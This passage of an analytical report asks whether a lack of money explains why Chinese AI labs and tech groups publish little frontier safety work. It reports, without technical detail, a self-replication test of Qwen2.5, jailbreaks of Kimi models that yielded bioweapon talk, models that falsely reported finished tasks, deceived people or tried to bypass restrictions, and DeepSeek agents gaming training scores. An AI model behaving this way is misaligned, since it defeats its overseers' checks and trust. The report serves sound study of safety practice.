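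The evaluation also mostly tests for harmful answers, as Chinese rules encourage. The supplement touches on frontier risks through HarmBench, which includes requests about chemical and biological weapons and about hacking. It does not measure whether R1 would help an attacker more than a search engine would, or whether the model might deceive its developers.

### The risk statement and V4

Also in September 2025, DeepSeek published a general explanation of how it trains its models. It lists two risks, wrong answers and misuse, and contains the brief account of evaluations and simulated attacks mentioned earlier. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that month, which suggests that DeepSeek published the explanation for regulatory reasons.

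That autumn the South China Morning Post reported, citing one unnamed source, that DeepSeek had been testing its models internally for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek has not published results from any such tests.

V4 came out in April 2026 and was far more capable than R1. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts it about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The report describes the hardware, the training data and how engineers kept training stable. It has sections on performance in Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. The SemiAnalysis count and the Future of Life Institute's file, described earlier, record no biological or cyber tests for V4 either. DeepSeek had published a jailbreak study of R1 in September 2025, but apparently published nothing comparable for V4.

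The account of V4's training makes it harder to blame this on a lack of equipment. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them. To train agents, it built a platform called DSec that runs programs in sandboxes, where an AI agent can act without touching real systems. One DSec cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Cyber tests need the same kind of platform, though DeepSeek would have had to supply the simulated targets and a few people to judge the results.

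### Which explanations fit

Thin margins can't explain why DeepSeek published so little frontier safety work between 2023 and early 2026. Its owner covered its costs, it had turned down outside capital, and it charged more for tokens than they cost to serve. Zhipu scored higher than DeepSeek in the AI Safety Index, even though it depends far more on investors and customers.

DeepSeek's case shows only that a Chinese lab can have a weak safety record even when low prices don't constrain it. The price war could still have affected DeepSeek's rivals.

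Scarce chips could still explain part of DeepSeek's safety record. If Liang's figure of 20,000 H100-equivalents is right, DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, and an ambitious study of how V4 works inside would have competed with its next training run for chips. Liang also said Huawei had allocated it another 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the large internet companies received. Basic tests would have needed much less compute. The question-and-answer and cyber tests priced earlier would have occupied 20,000 H100s for about four hours, assuming roughly the same chip speed as before, and V4-Pro should take less compute to run than the model used for that estimate.

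DeepSeek's small staff is a better excuse. About 200 people are listed as contributors to R1, so a safety team of 20 would have taken a tenth of them, compared with about 3 percent of Zhipu's research staff. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because solving the current problems in AI came down to that. Researchers that busy are unlikely to volunteer to run virology tests. But DeepSeek could afford to hire. Fortune (2025) reported that it paid recruits on the same scale as ByteDance, and the published parts of the transcript mention no plans to spend any of the new money on a safety team.

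The founder's aims are the explanation that best fits the record. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement was about "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and, unlike earlier versions of such statements, did not mention safety. Two years later, its analysts read the leaked minutes and found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Liang told investors that he protects the lab's research by refusing projects unrelated to its main goal. He described wrong answers, one of the two risks in DeepSeek's risk statement, as a product problem that was not a priority.

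Liang said the next model's first job should be to help DeepSeek build the one after it, and that AI could speed up AI research until progress became "non-linear". He saw no limit to this. Western labs treat this ability as a reason for extra tests, because people might lose track of what the models are doing. Liang could have raised the subject with his investors without spending anything.

Liang says that DeepSeek's researchers choose how to spend about half of their time and may use spare compute for their own ideas. Given that freedom, the absence of safety papers probably reflects whom DeepSeek hires as well as what Liang wants. It recruits mostly new graduates, for their curiosity about how to make models more intelligent. One senior researcher, Chen Deli, did tell a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, according to Reuters, but he was mainly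 worried about jobs.

### Objections to the test

A hedge fund's income is unreliable, so DeepSeek may have been less secure than it looked. On the fee terms assumed above, the fund that earned High-Flyer about $800 million in a very good year would have earned it only about $64 million in a year without gains, and a $10 million safety team would have cost 16 percent of that. The fund's assets also seem to have shrunk after 2021, perhaps by 40 percent. A careful owner might not hire permanent staff with such uncertain income. But Liang accepted that risk for the work he cared about, hiring model researchers at high salaries throughout the same years, and a few short-term testers would have been a far smaller commitment.

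DeepSeek is also only one case, and it is unusual in several ways besides its financing. Its founder has a strong view of what the company is for, it has few staff, and until recently it paid little attention to products. Any of these might have outweighed the benefit of having a rich owner. A more ordinary startup with the same money could have behaved differently, but no such Chinese startup exists for comparison. DeepSeek shows that a lab can have a weak safety record without thin margins, but we can't infer from it how much thin margins matter at Moonshot or StepFun.

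The most serious objection is that DeepSeek may have done safety work it has not published. If the South China Morning Post's source was right, and DeepSeek has been running frontier tests in private while poorer startups have not, then DeepSeek did do more, as the thin-margin explanation predicts. Liang's remark that publishing costs nothing counts against this, since researchers who like to publish would normally have published such tests too. Results on cyberattacks may be an exception, because a lab has reasons to keep quiet about what its open model can do, and its regulators might prefer it to. DeepSeek could easily settle the matter by publishing a summary of its V4 results without the dangerous details, as American labs do.

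## Safety work at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

DeepSeek is a single lab with an unusual founder, so it can't show how well-funded Chinese companies generally behave. The four tech groups are a broader test. They answer to the same regulators as Zhipu and MiniMax and face the same US chip controls, but they can pay for AI out of profits from shopping, games, advertising and search. If a lack of money kept the startups from frontier safety work, the groups should do clearly more of it. None of them appears to publish a safety budget, so this section relies on their public tools, papers and test results, and on outsiders' counts. This evidence leaves out any testing the groups keep private.

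### What the groups earn and spend

Alibaba (2026) reported a net profit of 64.5 billion yuan (about $9.6 billion) for July to September 2026, but only 19.9 billion yuan excluding investment gains and some other items. Tencent reported a profit of 63.6 billion yuan in its results for the same quarter.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that ByteDance was on course for a profit of about $50 billion that year. In May 2026 AI Signal (2026), a news digest, relayed a report that the company was considering about $70 billion of capital spending for the year. ByteDance is private, and neither figure comes from audited accounts. Baidu is much smaller than the other three. It made a profit of 23.8 billion yuan in 2024, then lost 11.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 after writing down the value of older equipment.

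| Group | Profit | Capital spending | AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 64.5 billion yuan, or 19.9 billion adjusted (July to September 2026) | 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter | Qwen 4 model in training; more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 |
| Tencent | 63.6 billion yuan, or 66.5 billion adjusted (July to September 2026) | 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter | Hy4 model, launched in November; WorkBuddy, an AI agent with over 10 million daily users |
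| ByteDance | about $50 billion (2025, reported estimate) | about $70 billion (2026, under consideration) | Seed models; paid tiers for the Doubao chatbot |
| Baidu | 23.8 billion yuan (2024) | – | Ernie models; a stock-market listing for its chip unit, Kunlunxin |

Tencent spent 32.4 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter, 42 percent more than a year earlier, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). At that pace it spends about 129 billion yuan a year, or $19 billion. A hypothetical team of 20 safety researchers would have taken 1.3 percent of Zhipu's research budget in 2025 but would take 0.03 percent of Tencent's. If Tencent spent 1.3 percent of its budget on safety researchers, it could employ more than 800 of them.

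Much of Tencent's research is unrelated to language models, since the company also develops games and payment software. But even if only a tenth of its research budget went to AI models, the 20 researchers would cost 0.3 percent of that tenth.

A defender of the economic explanation could reply that neither Alibaba nor Tencent has cash to spare. Alibaba's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. It had also launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for computing infrastructure. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026).

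Both groups ran short largely because they were buying computing capacity. Without its advance payments for compute, Tencent would have had 16.9 billion yuan left over. Alibaba attributed its higher capital spending to faster expansion, more expensive chip components and an expectation that customers would keep adopting AI agents, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). A company that can spend 50 billion yuan on equipment in three months could also afford 40 million yuan a year for a safety team.

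Tencent also subsidises AI heavily. DoNews reports that its operating profit for one quarter would have been 83.3 billion yuan without its new AI products. Tencent's comparable reported figure was 68.1 billion, so the products cost it about 15 billion yuan that quarter, enough to pay the 20 researchers for 380 years. Like the startups, Tencent loses money on AI, but it can cover the loss with income from games and advertising.

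The groups are also better supplied with chips. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (mid-2026), a Georgetown University research group's digest of Chinese technology news, reported that big Chinese tech firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries.

### What they have published

The table sorts the companies' main public safety output into frontier safety work, content compliance and ordinary security. Ordinary security means protecting software and data from hackers, which the companies did long before they had language models.

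| Group | Output | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, free models that screen prompts and answers | Mostly content compliance |
| Alibaba | Rates of harmful answers, published with the Qwen2 model | Content compliance |
| Alibaba | Four technical safety papers, by the Future of Life Institute's count | Frontier safety work |
| Alibaba | Principles for AI governance | Too general to sort |
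| Tencent | AI-Infra-Guard, a free security scanner for AI systems | Ordinary security |
| Tencent | Safety framework for data, algorithms and operations | Ordinary security and content compliance |
| ByteDance | AgentArmor, a defence for AI agents | Ordinary security, close to frontier safety work |
| ByteDance | Department for AI data and safety | Mostly model development |
| ByteDance and Baidu | Compliance services sold to other companies | Content compliance |

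Qwen3Guard is the hardest item to classify. Alibaba released it in September 2025 in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and one version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Its categories include sexual content, personal data, copyright and politically sensitive topics. It classes weapons instructions as violence and hacking advice as non-violent crime, so a company that ran it on its own servers would block some requests relevant to frontier risks. But it puts biological weapons and homemade guns in the same category, and it can't measure whether Qwen could help someone build either.

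Alibaba has made content filtering cheaper for startups by letting other companies download Qwen3Guard. Price is therefore a weaker excuse for not doing that kind of safety work.

Alibaba's published test results also concern harmful content. When it launched Qwen2 in 2024, it reported how often the model gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy, and compared the rates with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Mint describes the principles in the table as covering reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight, but they do not commit Alibaba to any particular test.

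Mint also reports that Tencent has an AI safety framework, which it describes as covering data, algorithms and operations. These are the subjects of an ordinary corporate security policy, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks cover dangerous capabilities. AI-Infra-Guard, a tool from Tencent's Zhuque security lab, also focuses on security. It searches the software around a model for known weaknesses, and newer versions try jailbreaks on the model itself. A company can use it to protect its AI service from hackers, but it doesn't test whether the model would help hackers attack other targets.

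AgentArmor, which ByteDance researchers published in 2025, defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The system tracks what the agent does with untrusted text and blocks actions that break its rules. It is meant to protect users from outsiders, but the same checks could help limit an agent that misbehaves for its own reasons, so it comes close to frontier safety work.

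ByteDance has reportedly formed an AI data and safety department, but judging by TechNode's description, most of its budget would count as ordinary model development. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department ranks alongside Seed, the group's model research unit, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. It grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and its reported tasks are finding and cleaning data, generating artificial data, setting standards and checking quality for ByteDance's models. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, which is closer to moderating content than to testing for cyberattacks. The department may take on more later.

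Baidu's most visible safety work is the filtering and testing services it sells to other companies. This suggests it already has tools and people for testing models.

All four groups have long employed security staff, some of whom could learn to run standard cyber tests, whereas a startup would have to hire for the job. In the budget model, this lowers F, the minimum cost of a useful team. The groups also have more money than startups, so it is harder to explain the scarcity of frontier work in the table by cost.

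Graylin found the same attitude at Chinese labs in general when he visited Shanghai. He and his colleagues say the labs mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own, pay little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and mostly don't prioritize loss of control. He doesn't say that the rich groups are any different.

### Concordia AI's counts

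The July 2026 edition of Concordia AI's annual review, *State of AI Safety in China*, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers the year to June 2026. The Cognitive Revolution, whose account of Chinese safety work relies heavily on Concordia's research, reports that five of ten Chinese developers publish safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis's much lower figure, 3.6 percent, is a share of models rather than companies. A company that publishes an evaluation of one flagship model would count among the five even if it released 50 other models without any.

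A total of five out of ten is compatible with very different patterns. DeepSeek is almost certainly one of the five, because its evaluation of R1 appeared in *Nature* that year. If the four tech groups are the other four, every rich group published and almost no startup did, as the economic explanation predicts. If only two of the groups are among the five, the groups were no more open than the other companies. Even in the first case, the groups may not have tested for frontier risks, because a test for insults or pornography also counts as a safety evaluation.

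The figure of 50 to 60 Chinese frontier safety papers a month comes from a database that Concordia AI also keeps. For the 2024 edition of its review, Concordia collected preprints and published papers and grouped them by subject, including alignment (making a model do what people intend), resistance to attack, evaluations and interpretability. It found that researchers were focusing less exclusively on toxicity and bias and paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, while interpretability research lagged.

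Most of this work comes from universities and state-backed labs rather than companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution. One paper it discusses, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers gave two open models software tools, told them to copy themselves, and checked whether a working copy was running afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters succeeded in 90 percent of trials, and a Meta model of similar size in 50 percent. A model that copies itself on instruction in a laboratory is much less alarming than one that decides to escape. But this was a loss-of-control test of an Alibaba model, run by a university that presumably has far less money than Alibaba.

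Shanghai AI Lab does more safety work in public than any of the four companies. AI Frontiers noted in October 2025 that the lab had published a framework for frontier risks. The lab and Concordia then tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, deception and self-replication. The lab also runs OpenCompass, a collection of hundreds of tests for language models, and a research programme that includes interpretability.

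Paul Triolo argues in Graylin and colleagues' report that the lab can evaluate advanced models well because it trains its own. People who build a model learn how to work with its internal data, its intermediate versions and the machines that run it. If he is right, Alibaba and ByteDance have the same expertise in larger teams.

Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has built a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks, and Tsinghua University opened a safety hub in July 2026. Academic research can't replace a test before launch, because an academic lab usually gets a model only after its weights are public, and may never get the weights of a closed model such as Alibaba's largest. Company managers may still think that universities and state labs are taking care of frontier safety.

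### Adjusting the counts for size

Alibaba has four safety papers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have none. But Alibaba is so much larger that its lead almost disappears after adjusting for size, so the gap is weaker evidence for the economic explanation than it first appears.

Alibaba's four safety papers against Zhipu's none is too small a difference to show that Alibaba devotes a larger share of its research to safety. Alibaba spent about 57 billion yuan on product development in the year to March 2025, about 18 times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. If Zhipu published at Alibaba's rate per yuan, we would expect about 0.2 papers from it. This overstates the gap in relevant spending, because most of Alibaba's development budget goes on shopping, logistics and cloud software. If only a tenth goes on AI models, Alibaba's relevant budget is 1.8 times Zhipu's, and we would expect 2.2 papers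 from Zhipu. A company with an average of 2.2 would still publish none about one time in nine by chance.

Even if the Future of Life Institute missed nine in ten Alibaba papers, the true total would be 40 in the 41 months to May 2026, or about one a month. That is less than 2 percent of the papers Concordia was recording each month by mid-2026.

The same problem affects CAICT's tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT assessed 15 models in July 2025, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Alibaba's large share reflects how many models it releases. CAICT rated one model "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high, and kept most of the reported results anonymous.

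Only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were rated medium or high. The totals don't show whether Alibaba, the richer company, did better than the startups. All four of the better-rated models could be Alibaba's, which would leave none among the startups' six. Or all four could be the startups', and both high-risk models Alibaba's. The tests also seem to have been mostly about the security of models that write code, so even a clear lead for either side would have shown little about biological weapons or loss of control.

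### How the groups compare with the startups

Alibaba and Zhipu are the closest matched pair, since both publish open weights and appear in the AI Safety Index. Alibaba's overall score was 0.87 and Zhipu's was 0.88. If Alibaba's wealth made a large difference to its safety work, reviewers who read both companies' files should have found some sign of it.

Unlike Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. It has not published the framework it promised there, so signing may have been an easy way to look responsible abroad. But the four groups could have gained the same benefit just as easily.

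In September and October 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered safety measures at three startups. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, DeepSeek worked on agents that cheat to get a high score in training, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. The only headline about Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu concerned ByteDance's new department. Headlines are weak evidence because editors choose what is new and interesting, but this balance is the opposite of what one would expect if the rich companies led on safety.

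Outside testers report similar problems in models from large companies and smaller labs. Mint mentions controlled experiments in which models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have finished tasks, tried to bypass restrictions, or deceived people. Nobody seems to have shown that the Alibaba models behaved better than the others.

Much of this evidence concerns Alibaba, because it publishes the most and the Index doesn't grade Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu. Each of those three might do more or less safety work than Alibaba. The only measure here that covers all four is SemiAnalysis's finding that none had published a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

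### Reasons to do more, and reasons to do less

Rich groups have some reasons to be more careful than startups. The Cognitive Revolution compares what each kind of company has to lose, and the groups clearly have more. Tencent's messaging apps, Weixin and WeChat, together have about 1.45 billion monthly users. If its AI helped someone commit a spectacular crime, the government could punish the whole company, while a startup in the same position would mostly risk its AI business.

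Alibaba and Tencent also need goodwill abroad. According to Graylin and colleagues, they are lobbying Washington to take them off lists that they consider unjustified. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Alibaba Cloud denies American allegations of military ties. Published tests for biological and cyber misuse would at least give the companies something to show American officials. They may have decided that such tests would not help get them off a list, and they could well be right, since the lists are mostly about military links.

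Several pressures work against safety spending. The most obvious is the shortage of chips. Lin Junyang was at Alibaba when he complained about delivery work, and demand has risen a great deal since then. Alibaba's recurring cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 67 percent in a year. Tencent said it had assigned more compute to selling model access and renting out chips, and users of its WorkBuddy agent consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day.

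But Alibaba chooses to rent chips to outside customers rather than give them to its own researchers. Its AI cloud business took in 61 billion yuan in the quarter, so setting aside a thousandth of that business's capacity for safety would mean giving up about 244 million yuan of revenue a year. That is six times the pay of the 20 researchers. The capacity set aside would be far more than the basic tests priced earlier would need, so a shortage of chips is no reason for Alibaba to skip them.

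Pressure from shareholders may limit safety spending more than the shortage of chips does. Alibaba's shares fell by about 40 percent in 2026, partly because investors worried about its spending on AI, and its finance chief promised "disciplined investments" with a focus on the return on capital. Frontier safety work has no return that an analyst could quantify. A manager under this pressure would find it easier to justify another data centre than another safety team, even though the data centre costs a thousand times as much.

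The groups' internal structure could also hinder safety work. Alibaba recently split itself into four units, with its cloud and computing in one and its AI model applications in another. If safety researchers in the second unit need chips from the first, the cloud managers lose revenue and get nothing in return. ByteDance's model researchers, its new safety department and its consumer apps are also in separate units. A startup has fewer such divisions, and its founder can order a test directly. Nobody has reported a dispute of this kind, so this is only an inference from how the companies are organised.

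Ignorance is not a good explanation for any shortfall in these companies' safety work. The host of The Cognitive Revolution learned that one big Chinese tech company, which he doesn't name, has an AI agent read American discussion of AI safety every day and write a report on it. Somebody there follows the subject, and presumably knows what tests OpenAI and Anthropic run.

Chinese rules don't make the groups do more either. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and mainly relies on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time. The groups have to follow the rules that do exist, even when this hurts their business. In mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, China introduced rules for AI companions that include measures against addiction and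 a ban on use by minors. These rules deprive apps like ByteDance's Doubao of potential users, which a safety test would not do.

### What money can and cannot explain

A lack of money can't be the reason that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance publish so little frontier safety work. A safety team would take up such a small share of their research spending that no plausible error in the figures would change this conclusion. Baidu's case is slightly less certain because its profits are smaller and recently turned into a loss, but it spent about 22 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times what Zhipu spent in 2025.

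Zhipu and Moonshot would probably do little frontier safety work even with Alibaba's money. Whatever keeps Alibaba from testing its models for biological risk, whether weak demand, a wish to catch up or a belief that the state should decide, probably affects these startups too. Lack of money could still matter if a startup wants a safety team and can't pay for one, but the large groups' behaviour makes this less likely.

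Evidence from these groups doesn't show which of those other reasons matters most. All four groups' models trail the best American ones, so their managers can give the same excuse as Zixuan Li at Zhipu. Tencent, for example, says only that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on one public leaderboard when it came out. A Chinese group that was rich, had caught up and still ran no dangerous-capability tests would be evidence of weak demand, but no such group exists yet.

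Private testing complicates this comparison more than it did for DeepSeek. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have long experience of reporting to regulators, and their large legal departments may advise against publishing anything a rival or a foreign government could use. They may also do safety work in affiliates. Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba holds a large stake, worked with CAICT to test DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. That was a test of content, but it shows that an Alibaba affiliate can examine a rival's model closely.

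The reason for this gap may be changing. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. If the regulator made testing for these risks mandatory, the four companies could comply within weeks, and how quickly they did so would show how much of the gap was due to cost.

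## Whether safety work grew when the startups raised money

The economic explanation predicts a jump in the startups' safety work within a year or two of a large raise. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all raised large sums between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so 2026 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The tech groups have been rich for years, so they can't be used for this comparison.

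Nobody outside the companies knows whether they hired safety staff with the money. The best available proxy is their public conduct, meaning whether they kept promises, published test results, and delayed or altered models. This can show when a company made a change it wanted people to see, but it misses private work.

### The sums

Moonshot closed a $500 million round at the end of 2025, which left it with more than $1.4 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* covers its next two rounds. In July it raised $3.5 billion after seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the valuation in the headline is in Singapore dollars).

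| When | Company | Amount | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Moonshot | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| January 8, 2026 | Zhipu, Hong Kong listing | about $0.6 billion | $7 billion |
| January 9 | MiniMax, Hong Kong listing | about $0.5 billion expected | $14 billion after the first day |
| Early 2026 | Moonshot | $700 million | $10 billion |
| May | Moonshot | about $2 billion | over $20 billion |
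| June | DeepSeek | about $7.4 billion | – |
| July | Moonshot | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| July | Zhipu, further share sale | $4 billion planned | about $65 billion |

Moonshot raised about $6.2 billion in three rounds in 2026, more than three times what the hypothetical startup in the budget model had after its large raise. A $10 million safety team would take 0.16 percent of Moonshot's $6.2 billion.

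This before-and-after comparison is weak, however, because a company with $1.4 billion in the bank could already pay for a safety team, and Zhipu's accounts show that it could too. If the companies could always afford a minimal team, raising more money would not produce a jump in safety work. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the money from the 2025 round would go to computing capacity and the K3 model.

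### Zhipu before and after its listing

Zhipu made its most important safety promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Zhipu as the only Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, which were not necessarily absent for lack of interest.

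According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised a safety framework that would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Zhipu missed that deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu among the companies that agreed to the commitments but have not published a framework. When METR updated the list, it moved Nvidia to the published group but left Zhipu where it was.

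That November, however, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Zhipu had published a framework and was putting it into practice. The institute may have relied on Zhipu's own account, as it did for Anthropic and xAI in the same comparison. In its July 2026 edition, which used evidence up to June 3, it found no published framework from Zhipu.

Zhipu had been listed for almost five months and still hadn't published a safety policy. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since Magic, an American coding startup far smaller than Zhipu, has published one.

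Zhipu's published test results changed more, though only on cyber. Five months after its listing, it was disclosing less about its flagship's hacking ability than it had in February 2026, when it published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, the hacking test. It released GLM-5.2 on June 16 with no results of its own for cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks on AI agents, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

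CAISI ran the missing tests and found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when they used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an overtly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks got it to obey instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

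These results are better than those of most Chinese open models. They don't reflect any filters on Zhipu's own service, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparisons are also mainly with other companies, so they can't show whether Zhipu had improved since its listing.

The clearest change came on August 14, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access in the meantime, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying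 open weights.

Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies when people download the weights and run the model themselves, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control what they did with it. One licence condition does last beyond the two weeks. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), some large companies that host the model must pass a Zhipu security review. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic go further, requiring organisations to register before they can use their most capable hacking models.

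Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives three sets of hacking scores but no refusal rates, no biology tests and no results from the two weeks of checks. It calls the hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed "faster than we expected", but Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both could be true, since training can produce more of a skill than a company planned. If Axios is right, Zhipu used compute to make the model better at hacking but spent only two weeks on public precautions.

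### MiniMax

MiniMax listed a day after Zhipu, and there is much less to report about its safety work. It joined the Seoul commitments after the original signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts it among four companies that joined late, but not among the twelve with published policies.

SemiAnalysis found no full set of dangerous-capability tests from MiniMax either, in a count of releases up to mid-September 2026, eight months after the listing. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade the company, so there are no scores from before and after the listing to compare.

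The only known change came in mid-2026, when the internet regulator had MiniMax add a block on malware requests. MiniMax had received the money from its listing about half a year earlier, so the regulator's demand is a likelier cause than the money.

### Moonshot

Moonshot does not appear among the Seoul signatories, so it had made no such promise. The best evidence about Moonshot comes from July 2026, the month of its largest funding round.

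Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testing institutes examined the model's hacking ability and published their findings on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Callahan (2026), writing for the news site Forkast, summarised the result as a failure of K3's safeguards to prevent offensive cyber use. Moonshot released the weights on July 27 as planned, whereas Zhipu chose to wait when it faced its own decision less than three weeks later.

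On the day the weights came out, the British security company Mindgard told Moonshot that its researchers had got past the safeguards of two Kimi models, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The models had then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether any of the information would have worked.

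After the findings became public, Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard. It welcomed outside testing in general but criticised the decision to publish. It does not appear to have released the review's conclusions.

In October Moonshot went further with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments where the model practises tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

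This is probably the most serious safety measure any of the startups has made public. Moonshot gave up some ability that customers might have wanted, and the loss is in the weights themselves, although a skilled user could train some of it back. The company presumably also used compute on the comparison version.

Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, though, and K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, a lab that trails them can easily meet this standard, and the standard loosens whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model. The reported measures also concern hacking, whereas Mindgard's most alarming finding was about biology.

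### Whether the changes followed the money

The table compares the four startups that raised money. The CyberGym scores come from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model card, so Zhipu either ran the tests on its rivals' models or chose which results to quote.

| Startup | Main funding in 2026 | CyberGym score | Public step against cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January and July | 84.5% (GLM-5.3) | Delayed the GLM-5.3 weights in August |
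| Moonshot | Early 2026, May and July | 80.0% (Kimi K3) | None for K3 in July; removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro in October |
| DeepSeek | June | 83.3% (August version of V4-Pro) | No delay or data removal reported |
| MiniMax | January | not listed | Blocked malware requests after the regulator's campaign |

All four startups raised money, but only two took a safety step of their own on a flagship model, so money alone was not enough. Hacking ability was not enough either, if Zhipu's figure for DeepSeek is right. However, CyberGym mostly measures whether a model can find known flaws, and GLM-5.3's biggest gains were in exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a harder test, Zhipu reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at a similar 21.4 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. On this measure, Zhipu went from well behind Mythos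 Preview to roughly level with it in two months, though the two testers used different set-ups.

That supports the catch-up argument Zixuan Li had made for Zhipu. But money could still have led indirectly to more safety work. Moonshot set aside its 2025 funding for K3, and a better model gave it more reason to worry about misuse. If so, the funding raised the risk of misuse before it led to more precautions.

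The changes at Zhipu and Moonshot were also narrow. They dealt with hacking, the subject that governments were raising with the two labs. A lab that used new funds to build a general safety team should eventually publish something on biology, deception or loss of control. Concordia AI found a similar split among the leading models it monitored in the first quarter of 2026, before the startups' largest funding rounds. Safeguards against misuse improved, while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

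### What else happened in July

Several other influences reached the labs within weeks of each other, at about the time Moonshot closed its largest round.

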